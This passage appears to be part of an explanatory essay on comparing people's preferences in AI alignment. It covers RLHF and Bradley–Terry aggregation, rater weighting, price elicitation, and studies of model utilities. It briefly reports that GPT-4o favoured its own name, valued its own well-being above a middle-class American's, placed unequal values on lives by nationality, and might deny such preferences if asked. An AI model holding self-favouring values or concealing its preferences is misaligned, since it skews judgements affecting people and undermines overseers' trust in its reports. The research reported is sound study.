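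The models then favoured the chosen currency in their own decisions. This is roughly the opposite of projection, because they adopted a preference they had wrongly attributed to others. They also took little account of how much evidence they had. When Yechiam and Tarabeih described an experiment to them in which people avoided losses, the models copied this behaviour about as much when the sample was 43 people as when it was 10,583.

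Language models have something like preferences about themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In one task, a model had to pair positive and negative words with its own name or a competitor's. GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name on its public website, but not through a programming interface, where it didn't seem able to identify itself. The researchers could then tell it that it was either ChatGPT or the competitor.

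| What GPT-4o knew | Pairings favouring GPT over Claude | Pairings favouring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 51% | 53% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| That it was the competitor (false) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The preference followed whatever identity the researchers had assigned, and it also affected more consequential judgements, such as evaluations of job candidates. This isn't projection, because a model that prefers its own name may still correctly predict that Ben prefers a competitor's product.

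To test for projection, researchers could tell one copy of a model that it loves opera and another that it hates opera, give both the same information about Ben, and ask each how much he would enjoy an evening of opera. Some difference would be reasonable with human subjects, because a person's own taste is some evidence of what other people like. But an assigned taste isn't evidence about anyone, so any difference between the two copies' answers would be a mistake.

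Some evidence suggests that a model can represent wants opposed to its usual ones. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a simple tool that reads information from a network's internal activations, trained to predict which tasks a model preferred. For one model, Gemma, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with preferences left out of its training. When the model played other characters, some of whom liked what the usual assistant disliked, the same probe predicted their preferences better than the assistant's own preferences did.

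This looks a little like Goldman's account of simulation, in that one mechanism for valuing things works on different pretend inputs. It may help a language model keep Ben's preferences separate from its own. But the characters' preferences were whatever the model produced when it played them, so the probe could predict them all correctly even if the model were completely wrong about Ben.

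## Comparing people's preferences when an AI is trained on many of them

The friend with the spare ticket has two people to compare, while companies that train language models may have thousands. They combine these people's choices into a single set of scores. Doing so always determines how much one person's preference counts against another's, but researchers seldom say so. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examines 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most of them never define values and use preferences instead.

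### One score for everybody

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that fits these picks, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard link between scores and picks, the Bradley–Terry formula:

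$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A rater picks A half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if A leads by 1, and 95% of the time if A leads by 3.

Suppose 60 raters mildly prefer A and would gain 1 each from getting it, while 40 strongly prefer B and would gain 3 each. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A gets 60% of the picks, and the fitted gap is

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41.$$

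The reward model therefore scores A higher, although the total gain is 60 from A and 120 from B. Those totals are meaningful only if the raters' units are comparable. If one unit for B's supporters is worth $k$ units for A's supporters, B is better when $120k>60$, that is, when $k$ is more than a half. The picks contain no information about $k$, or even about the gains of 1 and 3. By fitting one score to all the picks, the developer has in effect treated every preference as equally strong.

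Later steps can increase A's lead. If the language model originally gave A and B equally often, training it towards high scores changes the odds to $1.5^t$ to 1 in favour of A, where $t$ measures the strength of that training. At $t=1$ the model gives A 60% of the time, and at $t=5$ it gives A 88% of the time. Many developers also replace the raters' picks with the majority verdict before they fit the scores, so a 51–49 split has the same effect as a unanimous vote.

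With more than two answers, the method ranks them by how often each one beats a randomly chosen rival, as Halpern and colleagues explain. This is the Borda rule, which Greaves and Lederman considered for combining people's preferences between lives. It makes the result depend on which other answers happen to be in the comparison. Suppose we add a near-copy of B that everyone likes slightly less than B:

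| | Against A | Against B | Against the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Copy of B | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce nearly identical answers. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. This fixes the problem but doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers B.

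### Consistency as a stand-in for strength

Real raters don't always pick the answer they prefer, and their mistakes can give some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose the 100 raters choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Those who would gain 1 from A pick it 73% of the time, and those who would gain 3 from B pick B 95% of the time. A then gets 46% of all picks, so B wins, which is the correct result because B has the larger total gain.

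But suppose all the raters read more carefully, which doubles the gaps in the formula to 2 and 6 without changing what anyone would gain. A then gets 53% of the picks and wins, so the raters' care affects which answer the reward model scores higher. The same 53% could come from 100 raters who all preferred A very slightly. Halpern and colleagues show that pooled picks can't reliably identify the answer with the highest total welfare unless the chance of picking an answer rises linearly with the size of the gain.

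An obvious remedy is to fit each person's scores separately and then add them up. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose Ann picks detailed answers over short ones 95% of the time, and Ben picks short ones 73% of the time. The fitted gaps are 2.9 for Ann and 1.0 for Ben, so her preference counts about three times as much as his. Ann may care three times as much, or Ben may have chosen less consistently because he was tired or distracted. As with his choices between concerts and the cinema, we can't tell which explanation is right.

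Even with one person, consistent choices can mislead us about how strongly they prefer something. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that nearly everyone will pick an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula therefore gives both improvements about the same value.

The opposite mistake is to treat a strong internal conflict as indifference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe someone who has to say whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 other people. This person may answer differently each time because both considerations matter enormously. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag may do the same because neither matters. A method that infers how strong a preference is from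 how consistent the answers are would conclude that both people barely care. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say they are undecided, which greatly reduced the number of questions needed in their simulations. If people also said which kind of indecision they felt, that would help distinguish the two cases, but it still wouldn't put one person's conflict on the same scale as another's.

### Who gets how much weight

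Wojtowicz and colleagues also work out how much each rater's preferences count in ordinary training. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that the model will face the same mix of questions in use as in training. They prove that a model trained on pooled choices gives each person the same expected welfare as a lottery that answers every question by drawing a rater at random and following that rater's choice. A person's weight is therefore their share of the ratings. If Ann rates 300 pairs of answers and Ben rates 100 from the same set of questions, she has three times his weight. No one has to choose these weights, which depend on who signed up and how long they stayed.

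Such a lottery can lose almost all of the attainable welfare when a small group strongly prefers one option and a large majority weakly prefers the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this extreme pattern in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. In the kidney and food data, people differed more in the strength of their preferences than in their direction. This is somewhat reassuring, but the strengths were inferred from each person's choices, so some of the variation in strength may reflect how carefully people answered.

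One proposed remedy is to maximise total welfare while keeping everyone above a floor. Among 2,387 people who rated language models' answers, ordinary training left some worse off than if the model had chosen at random, and so did maximising total welfare without a floor. A floor can prevent this, but it lowers average welfare.

If the floor only requires that each person do no worse than under random choice, we can also check it for each person without comparing people. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 10, for example, doesn't change whether he meets it. But we still need a common unit for the total.

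Other researchers look for methods that limit the loss of welfare when the strengths of people's preferences are unknown. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Paul Gölz and others on the worst-case ratio between the best possible total welfare and the total a method achieves. Nash learning trains a model whose answers do as well as possible against any rival model's when raters compare them. If raters choose very consistently, its worst case is about as good as any method can achieve with one choice from each rater. But the proof assumes that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone is equally consistent. This is looser than the zero-one rule, since nobody's rewards have to reach either end of the scale. Like that rule, though, it fixes how one person's rewards compare with another's before anyone has rated anything.

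The usual justification for adding up utilities is a theorem like Harsanyi's. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) relies on such a theorem when it makes users' average utility the training target. It acknowledges, however, that the theorem is about gambles, while its own utilities cover definite outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem also would not determine how much weight each person's utility gets.

### Asking people how much they care

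Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for a second comparison can help a great deal. A 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. If we ask everyone the same question twice, people who don't care will often change their answer, and people with strong preferences will mostly repeat it. Under suitable assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Response times may provide more information, since people tend to decide faster when one option seems much better. Both methods assume that the same signs indicate the same strength of preference in different people, but someone might answer quickly because they read fast.

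Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. Five raters gave more than 25,000 judgements, and reported that naming a price made each judgement take only about 6–10% longer. The prices contain information that plain picks leave out, since a model trained on them predicted the prices of new comparisons with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on picks.

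Prices still aren't a common scale for people with different amounts of money. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by their standard deviation to correct for differences between raters. If one rater offers $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements and another offers $10, $20 and $30, both get the same numbers. This removes the effect of a difference in wealth, but it would also remove a real tenfold difference in how much the raters cared. Whitfill and Slocum can accept this because they want to serve one preference, the developer's, and say they aren't trying to combine different people's preferences. Their method is a clear improvement for that purpose.

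### Exchange rates in language models

A trained model may also place different values on different people's lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome with a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula in which each utility varies around an average. Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$ in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

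To compare groups, the researchers varied the number of people, $N$, and fitted a curve for each group $X$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

An exchange rate is the number of people in one group that has the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, about 10 lives in the United States had the same utility as one life in Japan. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, though Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

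The tenfold exchange rate reflects a modest difference in utility, because the model's utility rises slowly with the number of lives. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the utility gap between one Japanese life and one American life is $a\ln 10$, or about $2.3a$, the same as the gap between saving 100 people and saving 1,000 people in a single country. If $a$ differs between countries, the exchange rate changes with the number of people.

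Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that such exchange rates also depend on the model's task. They tested five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. They posed some questions on their own and others as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of kinds of outcomes stayed much the same, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. That would turn 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1. GPT-4o's preference for Japanese lives could remain after such a shift, but the 10 to 1 rate shouldn't be treated as a fixed fact about the model.

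It is also unclear how much these utilities influence what models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that 8,400 blind comparisons of quality showed no overall improvement in models' work when the models were working for a higher-utility outcome. The utilities may be better at predicting what a model says it would choose than how hard it works.

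### Asking a model to imagine being each person

A model's exchange rates at least put everyone on one scale, which the raters' picks did not. So perhaps a model could take the perspective of each of the 100 raters and work out how much each would gain, as Harsanyi's observer does before averaging.

Mazeika and colleagues do something similar on a small scale. They simulate an assembly of citizens using profiles from US census data, then train a model to match the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias. But if the simulated citizens only pick between options, combining their picks raises the same problem as combining real people's picks, because we can't tell from sixty picks for A and forty for B which side cares more.

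The model would instead have to rate how strongly each person feels. Suppose it rates Ann's disappointment at missing the concert at 6 and Ben's at 4, as Goldman's friend did. Both numbers are on one scale, which is the model's own. The friend has some reason to trust those numbers, because people have similar brains, but a language model doesn't have that reason. It may rate Ann's disappointment higher because people who play the violin write more vividly about music, or because its raters rewarded sympathetic answers about lonely people.

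Checking the ratings for consistency wouldn't reveal such a bias, since GPT-4o's exchange rates came from largely coherent preferences. Agreement among models wouldn't rule it out. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and suspect that this is because they learn from overlapping data. Models could therefore agree completely even if their ratings didn't measure anything.

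The best argument for using a model is that human writing is full of comparisons between people, such as who needed the seat more, whose loss was worse, or which child should have the last slice. A model that learned from these might give a fairly accurate summary of how people weigh each other's interests. On Binmore's view, there could be nothing more to know about how those interests compare. But the summary would include the weights that unjust societies have given to people they mistreated, and the model might apply different weights in a news article and a Reddit post.

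A model could still help in a more limited way, by finding out what is at stake for each person. In the case of the 100 raters, a developer needs only a reason to think that a unit for B's supporters is worth more or less than half a unit for A's, not an exact exchange rate. This isn't hard to judge if A is better worded and B gives the right dose of a medicine that its supporters take.
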